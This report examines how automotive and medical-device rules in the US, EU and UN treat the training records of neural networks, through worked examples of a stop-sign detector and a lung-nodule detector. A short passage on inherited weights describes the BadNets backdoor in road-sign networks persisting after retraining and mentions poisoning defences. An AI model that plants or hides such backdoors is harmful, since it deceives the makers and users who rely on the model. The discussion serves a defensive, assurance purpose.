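News reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that this was expected within roughly a month, and *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gave late July 2026. But in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official expected January 2027.

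Regulation 185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to block the regulation. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. Earlier reports that give a different date may have confused the date of the notice with the date of entry into force.

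The global technical regulation was established in June 2026 but binds no carmaker until a country adopts it. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that once a vote establishes such a regulation, each country begins its own process for adopting all or part of it. China already has a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

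### Protecting the data and the weights

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and use on the road, and to manage risks from suppliers. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a voluntary standard, for the engineering work. Together they give a carmaker good reason to control who can alter its training images, since a poisoned dataset could compromise a vehicle function. However, the regulation's list of example threats mostly covers vehicles, their connections and supporting servers, and does not include training data. A company that starts from that list could overlook the risk from a contractor who labels its training images, even if it secures the car's network connection thoroughly.

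The finished weights get more direct protection because they are part of the vehicle's software. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the maker to identify each software version relevant to a vehicle's approval, keep data for checking its integrity, and protect updates against tampering. A fingerprint of SMIRK's 14 MB file would serve for the integrity check. It would detect a file replaced on its way to the cars, but if someone replaced the file before the maker took the fingerprint, every car would receive the wrong network without the check detecting it.

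ISO/SAE 21434 also recommends, but does not require, that makers be able to recreate the environment they need to handle security incidents, such as their build tools, for as long as they support the product. If a maker applied this to its training environment and kept the old library versions and settings, it would have a much better chance of repeating an old run, provided it had also kept everything else the training specification names.

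### Repeatable training and independent proof

The strongest basis for requiring repeatable training is an older rule in ISO 26262 on configuration management, the practice of keeping track of versions. One of its aims is that a team can identify its work products and the conditions under which it created them, and reproduce them in a controlled way at any time. Engineers can usually meet this aim for hand-written software by recompiling the same source code. Applied to a neural network in the same sense, the rule would require a complete training specification and a training run that somebody can repeat.

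But "reproduce" can also mean retrieving the right file and its records from an archive. Most teams would find this much easier, and it satisfies the rule's practical purpose, which is to know exactly what is in the car. The standard doesn't specify whether a retrained network has to match the original bit for bit, match it within a tolerance or just perform as well, so an assessor who demanded a repeat would have no criterion for judging the result. ISO/PAS 8800 has no section on repeating a training run, and its subsection on principles for training and evaluation is less than a page long.

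Independent review is a firmer requirement, but it applies to the maker's evidence. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 calls for a safety assessor who is independent of the developers in management, resources and release authority. The assessor may still work for the same company and does not have to repeat the training. Under the UN rules, an authority or an outside assessor examines the safety case, and the rules also provide for track tests to confirm the maker's results. An outsider may therefore check the maker's claims about how the car drives by testing the car, but none of these documents appears to provide for a similar check on its claims about how it trained the network.

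Automotive standards and rules require only controlled and recorded work, which corresponds to the documented process, the loosest of the four standards for a match. They also allow a team to count a repeated run as a way of detecting tool errors, or to use it as evidence in a safety case. A carmaker that wants such evidence from its supplier will have to put it in the contract, including who repeats the run, on what hardware, and how much the two sets of weights may differ.

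## A worked example: the training evidence for a stop-sign detector

ISO/PAS 8800 lets suppliers choose their evidence about training. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British national standards body, shows what one safety engineer would choose. It follows a network that finds road signs for a self-driving car, from the first vehicle requirement to the final tests. The example covers a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, so a real project's records would probably contain more. ISO is now preparing its own worked examples in a project that began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

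### From missed signs to a score

The example starts with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of stop signs on a typical 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car can miss it in a few and still stop in time. After allowing for frame rate, speed and braking distance, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

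- The network detects a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement follows the wording in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example. The BSI version forbids detecting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this rules out only near-constant false alarms.

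How safe the car is at these two percentages depends on how the errors cluster. A network that detected 19 out of every 20 signs in every frame and missed the other one in every frame could meet the 95% target, but the car would drive past one stop sign in twenty. At ten frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate means about six false detections a minute, so the software that controls the brakes has to wait for several detections before it acts.

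Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, a *mean average precision* (mAP) of at least 0.90. The score depends on how well the network's box overlaps the correct one, measured as *intersection over union*:

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

A box counts as correct if its IoU is above a chosen cut-off, often 0.5. *Precision* is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the average of the precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precision over the classes of sign. For a detector of stop signs alone, the two are equal because there is only one class.

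A good mAP does not guarantee that the network meets the 1.2-metre requirement. Suppose a box is 10% too wide and 10% too tall. Its IoU is 1/1.21, or 0.83, which passes a cut-off of 0.5. But if the car judged distance only from the sign's apparent size, it would place a sign 80 metres away at about 73 metres. Hawkins recognises the problem and says the team has to justify the cut-off by calculating distances from the video images. mAP also averages over many confidence thresholds, while the car uses only one, so two networks with the same mAP may miss different numbers of signs on the road.

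A further requirement is that the network reach 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

### The data and the choice of model

The example has five data requirements:

| Requirement | How the team meets it |
|---|---|
| Images are representative of those from the car's camera | The camera is a different one, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
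| Signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that the UK does not use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Annotators receive training, and someone checks a random sample of boxes |
| Every type of sign has the same number of images | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed limits |
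| The images include every viable combination of the weather, lighting and other conditions | The team adds synthetic images, because there is too little heavy rain |

The full collection has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, and the team sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. The collection is too small to meet the last requirement. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three conditions have three each, so there are 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for all 43 classes would take 74,304 images, minus those for combinations that cannot occur. The second and fourth requirements also conflict, because removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks.

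The team trains many candidate networks and uses the internal test images to find those that meet the requirements. From these it selects a *Pareto optimal* one, meaning that no other candidate has fewer misses without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses. Several candidates may qualify, so someone still has to judge how much worse a missed sign is than a false alarm.

People who took no part in development then assemble a separate set of verification images. They include extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The fog test uses a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *DeepCert*. It blends every pixel with one fog colour:

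hazy pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0.5, the contrast between the sign and its background is half its original level. Hawkins reports that the selected network, "Model 3b", keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to that level. To use this result in a safety case, the team would also need to know what density of real fog ε = 0.5 represents. The formula treats every pixel alike, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

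The haze result may not come from a stop-sign detector. Paterson and colleagues (2025) call their version of the plot illustrative. It is labelled "Model 3B", which in the *DeepCert* paper is a network that classifies seven German speed-limit signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The shared label is the only evidence that these are the same network. DeepCert can also prove robustness mathematically, but Paterson and colleagues (2021) did this only for their two smallest networks, on 30 images. In their ordinary tests, haze seemed to have almost no effect on the recognition of one speed limit, because the networks gave that answer even when shown a solid block of colour.

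### AMLAS and its development log

Hawkins builds the safety argument in the style of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team writes a piece of the safety case by filling in a standard pattern of claims and evidence.

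| Stage | What the team does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which vehicle safety requirements the network has to meet | Requirements, descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into targets for performance and robustness | Results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the images | Data generation log, validation results |
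| 4. Model learning | Trains candidates and selects one | Model development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the selected network independently | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the network and tests the system | Integration test results |

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues (2025) describe a prostate cancer system that could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Its designers had not identified this hazard until the system was used in clinics, and the team had to revise the original hazard analysis.

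At the model-learning stage, the safety case makes four supporting claims: that the selected network meets its requirements on the internal test images, and that the team chose a suitable type of model, suitable parameters and a suitable development process. Internal test results support the first claim, and the development log supports the other three. Hawkins and colleagues require the log to document and justify all key decisions, including the choice of software such as PyTorch.

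These claims concern whether the team made good decisions. They do not cover whether the computers carried out those decisions, or whether the selected file came from the run in the log. If a file from a run that crashed early scored well enough on the internal tests, all four claims would still appear supported.

For simulated data, the guidance also advises recording the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the data collection, but it gives no similar advice for training runs. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK, and their 34 documents and data sets come from AMLAS's list of evidence. That may be why their training log could omit the seed, the hardware and the fingerprints without leaving an obvious gap in the safety case.

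Extra records could close much of this gap. Those proposed below are based on the weaknesses of this example, and neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor AMLAS requires them.

### Weights from a truck

The stop-sign network is a YOLO detector, like SMIRK's, and its training starts from weights that an autonomous truck used. The log would record that the team chose these weights because both vehicles encounter similar scenes, which makes training faster. An assessor would have to trust that the team loaded the intended file and that whoever trained the truck's network did so properly. The five data requirements don't help much, because the team applies them only to its own images. The truck's images also shaped the weights, and they probably came from a camera mounted much higher than a car's.

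Inherited weights can carry hidden behaviour into a new network. In the *BadNets* experiments, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American road signs and then retrained it on Swedish ones. The retrained network was 25% less accurate on average when the trigger was in the image. Methods for removing backdoors from detectors are still under development. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that one such method worked considerably better on YOLOv5 when it left the early, general-purpose layers unchanged.

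Problems can carry over from the original network without an attacker. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in that network can persist even if the new training data does not contain them. However, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) corrected inherited biases with fairly small changes to the new data, often with little loss of performance. The stop-sign team could try the same, but it would first need to know which bias to look for.

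A record of the weights' origin would help. It would contain a fingerprint of the starting file, the name of whoever trained it, and the training specification, including the data. An assessor could then confirm which file the team started from and check whether any of the truck's training images reappear among the verification images. The record would not show that the truck's run followed its specification. The team would need evidence from that run to show this, or it could avoid the question by training from scratch, at greater expense.

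### German signs and artificial rain

Under AMLAS, the team should explain in the data generation log why it reused German images, and record that it removed signs that the UK does not use. But the log cannot show that the training program opened the cleaned folder instead of the original, so the team should add a fingerprint of the files that the program read.

The split between training and test images also needs to be recorded. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size, country and number of classes match a public collection described in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), which has 51,840 images in 43 classes. If this is the dataset Hawkins used, it contains only about 1,700 physical signs, each photographed 30 times as the car approached. With a random 20% test set, almost every test image would show a sign that also appears in the training set. Stallkamp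 and colleagues avoided this by keeping all 30 pictures of a sign in the same set. Hawkins says only that the team set aside 20% of each class, not whether it kept pictures of the same sign together.

Such leaks are common in road images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found that, under two standard ways of dividing a public set of licence-plate photographs, 46.9% and 67.6% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. A dataset's fingerprint would still match if the dataset were badly divided, so the record should also list which physical sign each image shows.

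The German collection also contains only daytime images, and each is a close crop of one sign, so it could not teach this detector to find signs in a whole street scene. Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, a companion set for that task, has only 900 images. According to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*, the German collection's annotation files released before 17 January 2011 gave some image sizes wrongly by a pixel. That error is probably harmless, but two versions of the annotations exist for the same pictures, and the dataset's name does not distinguish them.

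The team fills in the missing weather by using simple formulas to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, and someone checks a random sample of the AI-generated images. The log would record the shortage, the method and the result of the check, but not which version of the generator the team used, how many images it rejected, or whether the verification team used the same generator. If both teams did, a good score might mean only that the network works on rain produced by that generator.

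Fingerprinting the generated images is safer than recording how to regenerate them, because a later version of the generator may produce different images. Each synthetic image should also carry the identifier of its source photograph. Otherwise, a photograph could end up in the training set and its rainy copy in the test set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, generally keeps altered copies in the same group as their source and assigns whole groups to training or testing. As a result, no test image shared a group with a training image, compared with 75% of test images under a random split.

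### One file among many candidates

The development log records why the team chose YOLO, how it adjusted the training and how much each change improved the results. With many candidates, the team could easily attach an explanation to the wrong file. The car might be just as safe, since the verification team tests whatever file it receives, but the recorded reasons would be for choosing a different network. Recording each candidate's fingerprint in its log entry, the verification report and the release record would prevent this mix-up.

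Fingerprints cannot show that the training program followed the recorded settings, so the team would need replayable checkpoints, from which a verifier can repeat part of the run. The saved state of the random number generator is especially important because the team uses *image mix-up*, which blends randomly chosen pairs of training images in random proportions. A verifier who restarted with different random numbers would train on different images.

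A small detector's checkpoints take little storage. SMIRK's 7.5 million weights take 30 MB in FP32, so a checkpoint three times that size takes 90 MB, and a hundred of them take 9 GB. The team doesn't know in advance which candidate it will select, so it would have to save checkpoints for all of them, or 450 GB for fifty candidates. It could instead retrain the selected candidate with full records, but the new network might differ from the original.

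Hawkins excludes hardware failures and faults in the platform that runs the network from the example, assuming the maker deals with them elsewhere. ISO 26262 covers them for the car's computer, but the maker could still overlook a defective GPU in the training cluster. Replaying part of the training run on a different machine could reveal such a fault if it affected that part.

The file in the car may also differ from the file that training produced. Paterson and colleagues (2025) suppose that the car needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights at lower precision, and they recommend repeating the verification tests on the car's hardware. Converting the file changes its fingerprint, so the record would need both fingerprints and the converter's version and settings. Without these, an assessor could link the training run to the original file but not to the one in the car.

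## What medical device rules ask of training

Device regulators look more closely at training than vehicle regulators do. Before a company can sell a tumour detector in the United States, FDA reviewers normally read an account of its training images, its labels and how it built the network. In the European Union, an independent certification body does a similar review. Neither normally repeats the training, so verification depends heavily on which records the maker has to keep and who reads them.

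### How image software becomes a device

US law treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Some programs that advise clinicians are exempt, but Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Under guidance from January 2026, the FDA may choose not to regulate a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings about a nodule, but a program that finds the nodule in the scan is a regulated device.

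The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most image-analysis software falls in the middle one, class II. The maker usually files a *510(k)*, a submission arguing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. If no such device exists and the risk is moderate, the maker can file a *De Novo* request, and the FDA creates a new category with its own *special controls*. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly.

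Software that searches images from a swallowed capsule camera got its own category this way. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the classification first applied in December 2023, and the FDA published the order almost three years later. The category's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

A 510(k) compares a new device with an existing one, called the predicate, and includes little about how either was made. The FDA draft on AI-enabled devices allows an AI device to be equivalent to a predicate without AI, and therefore without a training run, if the two have the same intended use and the AI device raises no different questions of safety.

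In the EU, Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices has applied since May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tumour detector could plausibly belong to any of the three, depending on what the radiologist does with its output. All three require a *notified body*, an independent organization that a government has designated to certify devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system every year. It also makes unannounced visits, which can include suppliers and subcontractors, so it could inspect the company that labelled the scans.

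### Quality systems, risk and software

Device makers on both sides of the Atlantic work mainly from three international standards:

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | Its closest approach to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | 2016 | The quality system: design, suppliers, production, records | Control of outsourced work; design records |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Risk management: finding hazards, reducing risk, watching for new problems | Checking that each risk control is in place and works |
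| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | The software life cycle | Recording how the maker created the released software |

ISO 13485 became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when a new FDA quality rule took effect. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on planned changes, the rule replaces most of the agency's older quality requirements with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485.

Under ISO 13485, a device maker remains responsible for work it outsources and has to control that work in proportion to the risk. This responsibility covers the processors a company rents and the labels it buys. The company can largely choose how to control them, but a signed quality agreement with a cloud provider is not evidence that the provider's chips did the arithmetic correctly.

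ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate a production process when later inspection cannot verify its output, so that defects would show up only in use. Sterilization is the usual example. Opening a sterile package to test it ruins it, so manufacturers validate the sterilizer and record the temperature and time for every batch. Training a network is somewhat similar, because testing cannot reveal every fault that training might have introduced.

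But the rule covers production, and makers normally treat training as design. They train one set of weights and then copy the file, and copying is easy to verify. That reading seems right for a network trained once, but it is harder to defend when a maker runs the same training script every month on new scans, because that looks much like production.

ISO 14971 can also require a maker to verify training. Suppose a maker finds that its detector may miss nodules in patients with emphysema, and decides to reduce the risk by training on 1,000 scans of such patients. The training data is then a risk control, and the maker has to verify both that the control is in place and that it works. Strictly, the control is in place only if the training program read those scans with the right labels. The maker needs evidence from the run to show that, though many auditors would be satisfied with a count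 of the scans in the archive.

IEC 62304 grades software from A to C according to the injury a failure could cause, and requires more work for the higher classes. For classes B and C, the maker has to document the procedure and environment used to create the released software. For hand-written code that means the source files, compiler version and build settings, and the natural equivalent for a neural network is a training specification. Neither the 2006 text, which predates deep learning, nor the 2015 amendment mentions random seeds or how closely a second training run should match the first. IEC has been preparing a second edition.

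### What the FDA wants to read

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers training in much more detail than any of these standards. It was still a draft in October 2026. The agency had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it has since moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Makers can use the draft as a good guide to what reviewers will ask, but neither it nor a final version would bind them.

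The FDA asks the maker to name the hospitals that supplied the data and to give the collection dates, the size of each dataset and its known limitations. If some images are synthetic, the maker should explain how it generated them and why they suit the purpose. It should also describe how it removed wrong, duplicate or incomplete records from the development data. Test images should get only the processing that images will get in use, because testing on specially cleaned scans would overstate the network's performance.

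The agency asks that each annotator work without seeing the others' decisions and that the maker explain how it measures their consistency. It also asks for version control of the datasets, which may matter more for training integrity than anything it asks about annotators, because a training program can still load an old label file.

On **separation of data**, the maker should report how it divided the development images, what it used each part for, and how it kept the test images away from the developers. The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

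On **model development**, the maker should describe the optimizer, the learning rate and other settings, the loss function and the choice of any thresholds. If it started from a pre-trained model, it should name the dataset used to train that model and say how it obtained the weights. This information would have filled a gap in the log for the stop-sign detector that began with a truck's weights. Under the draft, the maker should also summarize training performance, for example with loss curves. These curves are the only item on the list that the run itself produces, and they are weak evidence because the loss can look normal during a silent failure like BLOOM's.

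The FDA also asks makers to list any differences between the model they tested and the one they released, and to assess whether those differences affect safety. The agency says it is worried that a developer might adjust the model after seeing the test results. If the record included model fingerprints, it would also expose accidental mix-ups between candidates.

The cybersecurity part names data poisoning as a threat and mentions backdoors planted in training. Its suggested defences include authenticating data, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic hashes (file fingerprints), though a hash can't reveal changes that a labelling contractor made to images before it was computed.

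The draft asks for a description of all this, but a reviewer could check very little of it from the submission alone. The FDA generally does not assess a maker's compliance with the quality rule when it reviews a 510(k). Inspectors do that separately, at the company. As a result, the reviewer who understands the network may never see the training logs, and inspectors with access to them may have limited time to interpret them.

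Also in January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators from many countries coordinate their rules, published ten principles of *Good Machine Learning Practice*. They build on a 2021 list from the US, Canadian and British regulators. Several directly concern training. Makers should follow good software engineering and security practices, keep training data independent of test data, choose suitable reference standards, fit the model's design to the available data, and manage the risks of retraining. To keep the data independent, makers should consider whether the two sets share patients, hospitals or equipment, as well as whether they share files. The public brain-scan collection that Huang and colleagues studied could not meet this principle, because its release has no patient identifiers. The principles are short and set no thresholds, so two makers can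 both follow them and keep very different records.

### Changes that the regulator approves in advance

Makers often want to retrain a network after release. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, which takes months to review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, under which the FDA authorizes specified future changes together with the original device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI on 4 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025. The reissued version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), keeps the same basic structure for a plan: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues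 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

For training, the important part of the plan is the method. In its December 2024 text, the FDA calls this the *modification protocol* and divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updating. A change counts as consistent with the plan only if the plan describes it and the maker carried it out using the protocol's methods. A change made by a different method is therefore inconsistent with the plan, even if the result is good.

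This is unusual among the rules discussed so far. A company that trains its first model in an unplanned way can describe what it did and let the reviewer judge the result. Once it has an authorized plan, the procedure itself is legally binding. The FDA gives "data management or re-training failure" as an example of a deviation, along with missing a performance target. Deviating from the plan would generally make the device *adulterated* and *misbranded*, legal terms for products that a company may not ship across state lines. The agency can seize devices or ask a court to stop their sale. A company does not deviate merely by not making a planned change, or by filing a new submission for it.

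The FDA does not plan to check each retrained version before release. The maker decides whether it has followed the authorized plan, documents the change in its quality system and ships the update. Even if the maker later files a new submission for some other change, the agency does not intend to review whether earlier updates were adequate. It asks for a summary of them so that it understands the current device. The maker's records are therefore the main evidence that the retraining followed the plan.

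To limit gradual drift, another company that cites the device as a predicate in its own 510(k) has to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan. A retrained version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The protocol should also compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If it used only the most recent version, a device could lose half a percentage point of accuracy at every update and still pass each time.

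### A lung-nodule detector on new scanners

A hypothetical detector marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans. The FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers, and the authorized plan lets the maker retrain it for scanners from a third. The FDA gives a similar hypothetical example, in which software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays is updated to work with additional X-ray machines.

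Scanners differ in sharpness and noise, and a network can learn these differences by mistake. The FDA draft warns of what happens when all the diseased cases come from one instrument. If most scans from the new machines came from a cancer centre, nearly all would contain nodules, and the network might come to treat the new scanner's grain as a sign of disease. The plan therefore has to specify more than a number of scans. The figures here are invented:

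| Part of the protocol | What the maker committed to |
|---|---|
| Data | Add 4,000 scans from the new scanners, half without nodules, from eight hospitals |
| Labels | Three radiologists mark each scan independently; a nodule counts if at least two agree |
| Separation | Test scans come from three other hospitals, and staff outside the development team hold them |
| Retraining | Start from the cleared weights; same network and loss function; 20 epochs at a stated learning rate; release the final checkpoint |
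| Test | On 600 nodules from the new scanners, show a sensitivity of at least 87%; no more than one false mark per scan; no loss beyond a stated margin on the old scanners |
| Update | List the new scanners on the label, notify hospitals, monitor results, keep a way to restore the old version |

*Sensitivity* is the medical term for recall. The cleared version found 90% of nodules, and the plan allows a loss of up to three points. Because 600 nodules are only a sample, the maker has to show that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 87%:

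p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 600) ≥ 0.87

Here p is the share of nodules the network finds in the test. If each nodule counts as an independent case, the network has to find at least 537 of the 600, or 89.5%.

Suppose the retraining goes as planned, the network finds 552 nodules, and the false marks and the results on the old scanners are also within their limits. The maker then updates the label, tells its customers and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

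Suppose one of the radiologists leaves halfway through, only two people mark the remaining scans, and the test results are just as good. The FDA's guidance describes a closely similar case, in which the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings had to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The agency concluded that the change needed a new submission, even though the plan included it. The same would probably apply here, because requiring two votes out of two is stricter than requiring two out of three, so some real nodules would lose their labels.

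An error that nobody notices is more worrying. Suppose a script that converts the radiologists' marks silently drops nodules that touch the chest wall, so the network learns to treat them as background. If 30 of the 600 test nodules touch the wall and the network finds 15 of them instead of 27, its total falls from 552 to 540, which is still enough to pass. The maker has departed from the protocol and the device is probably legally adulterated, but everyone involved believes the update was compliant. Comparing the number of marks before and after conversion would have caught the error in minutes. The FDA's questions about data consistency and traceability give a maker good reason to run this check, but nobody is obliged to run it unless the protocol includes it.

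If the retrained network fails its test, for example by finding only 530 nodules, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA allows another test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a test computer that loaded the scans upside down. Retraining with a new seed in the hope of a better score is different, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A network whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% has about a 4% chance of passing. With ten such networks and a fresh test set for each, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. Reusing a single test set makes the attempts less independent, but the developers learn more about those particular patients each time. The FDA asks makers to say how they will prevent this, and they should at least log every attempt.

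Finally, suppose the run crashes after 14 of the 20 epochs and an engineer releases the last saved checkpoint, which passes the test. The protocol specified 20 epochs, so the maker has deviated from it. Whether the deviation is *significant* is less clear, and the agency strongly encourages makers who consider a deviation insignificant to discuss it with reviewers. If the protocol had only required training until performance on the tuning data stopped improving, the 14-epoch checkpoint might have complied.

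The legal consequences thus give makers a reason to write loose protocols. If the plan names a seed, library version or GPU type, departing from it could make a good update illegal. The FDA, however, asks for specific changes that it can trace to specific tests, and a reason for each planned change to the network or its settings. It does not ask for the seed, the hardware or a tolerance for repeated runs. A sensible compromise would be to authorize a range in the plan, such as any of three named library versions, and to record the exact choice before each run. The maker would keep some flexibility, and a verifier would still have a fixed specification to check the run against.

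### Models from another company

All this assumes the maker controls the training from start to finish. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that many of these devices are built on another company's general-purpose model, and that their makers know little about its training data or architecture. This makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the device or the underlying model.

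The same difficulty would arise if the lung-nodule company adapted a large licensed imaging model. It could fully document its own 20 epochs, but it would need the supplier to identify the dataset behind the original weights, which the January 2025 draft recommends naming. Its change control plan also would not protect it if the supplier replaced the model without notice.

The paper mainly proposes testing such devices more like clinicians, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical use. This is reasonable when nobody can obtain the training records, but it leaves unanswered the questions that only those records can answer, such as whether the benchmark cases were in the supplier's training data. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency has not committed to the approach.

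### The EU's AI Act

The EU's device regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. It also requires repeatable performance, but this applies to the finished device. It has no separate rules for training data. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) provides those rules, and it treats an AI system as *high-risk* if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. Nearly all tumour detectors meet this definition.

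For high-risk systems, the Act sets several duties that bear on training:

- **Data.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The maker must manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data, and look for biases.
- **Documentation.** The technical file must describe the development steps, the training methods, the origin of the data, the labelling procedures and any use of pre-trained systems. Test reports need a date and the signature of whoever is responsible.
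- **Records.** The system must automatically log events while it is in use. This duty does not extend to logging the training run.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The maker must declare the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would remove medical devices from the group to which the high-risk requirements apply directly and regulate their AI through device law instead. If it becomes law, these duties may apply to device makers in a different form. For now, notified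 bodies assess AI devices under the device regulation, and the three international standards remain the usual evidence.

The AI Act has its own version of the change control plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker determined in advance and included in the technical file are not substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment under the Act. The device regulation's separate rules on changes still apply, so the lung-nodule company could not simply reuse its American plan in Europe.

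The Act also gives an outside assessor, the notified body, unusual access. Where relevant and necessary, it can get full access to the training, validation and test datasets. If it has exhausted all other reasonable means and cannot establish conformity, it can make a reasoned request for access to the "training and trained models", including their parameters. If it finds that the training data did not meet the requirements, the maker must retrain the system before applying again. With the data, the weights and a complete specification, a notified body could in principle repeat a training run.

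It would have no duty to do so, and the maker would have no duty to keep the seed, optimizer state or intermediate checkpoints that would make a close repeat possible. None of these American, European or international rules requires a maker to prove that a particular file came from a particular run. US law has the closest prohibition, because departing from an authorized retraining procedure can make a device illegal to sell even if it passes every test. European law gives outsiders the most access to inspect training. A maker that wants to show compliance with either will have to produce the evidence on its own initiative, which is easiest during the run.

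## Records, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs of training

The easiest evidence for a maker to collect during a training run is a record of fingerprints of the files the program read, the settings it used and the weights it produced. This record is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest. Secure hardware can write part of it instead, so the verifier relies less on the maker and more on the hardware's manufacturer. A cryptographic proof lets an outsider check the arithmetic without seeing the data or the weights, but producing one takes far more computing than the training did. All three methods let the verifier check whether a model came from a given training run without repeating it.

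### Fingerprinting a dataset

Programs compute fingerprints with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. A common hash function, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The fingerprint of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Changing a single bit, which turns the word into "Hello", gives a fingerprint that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Trying files at random would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

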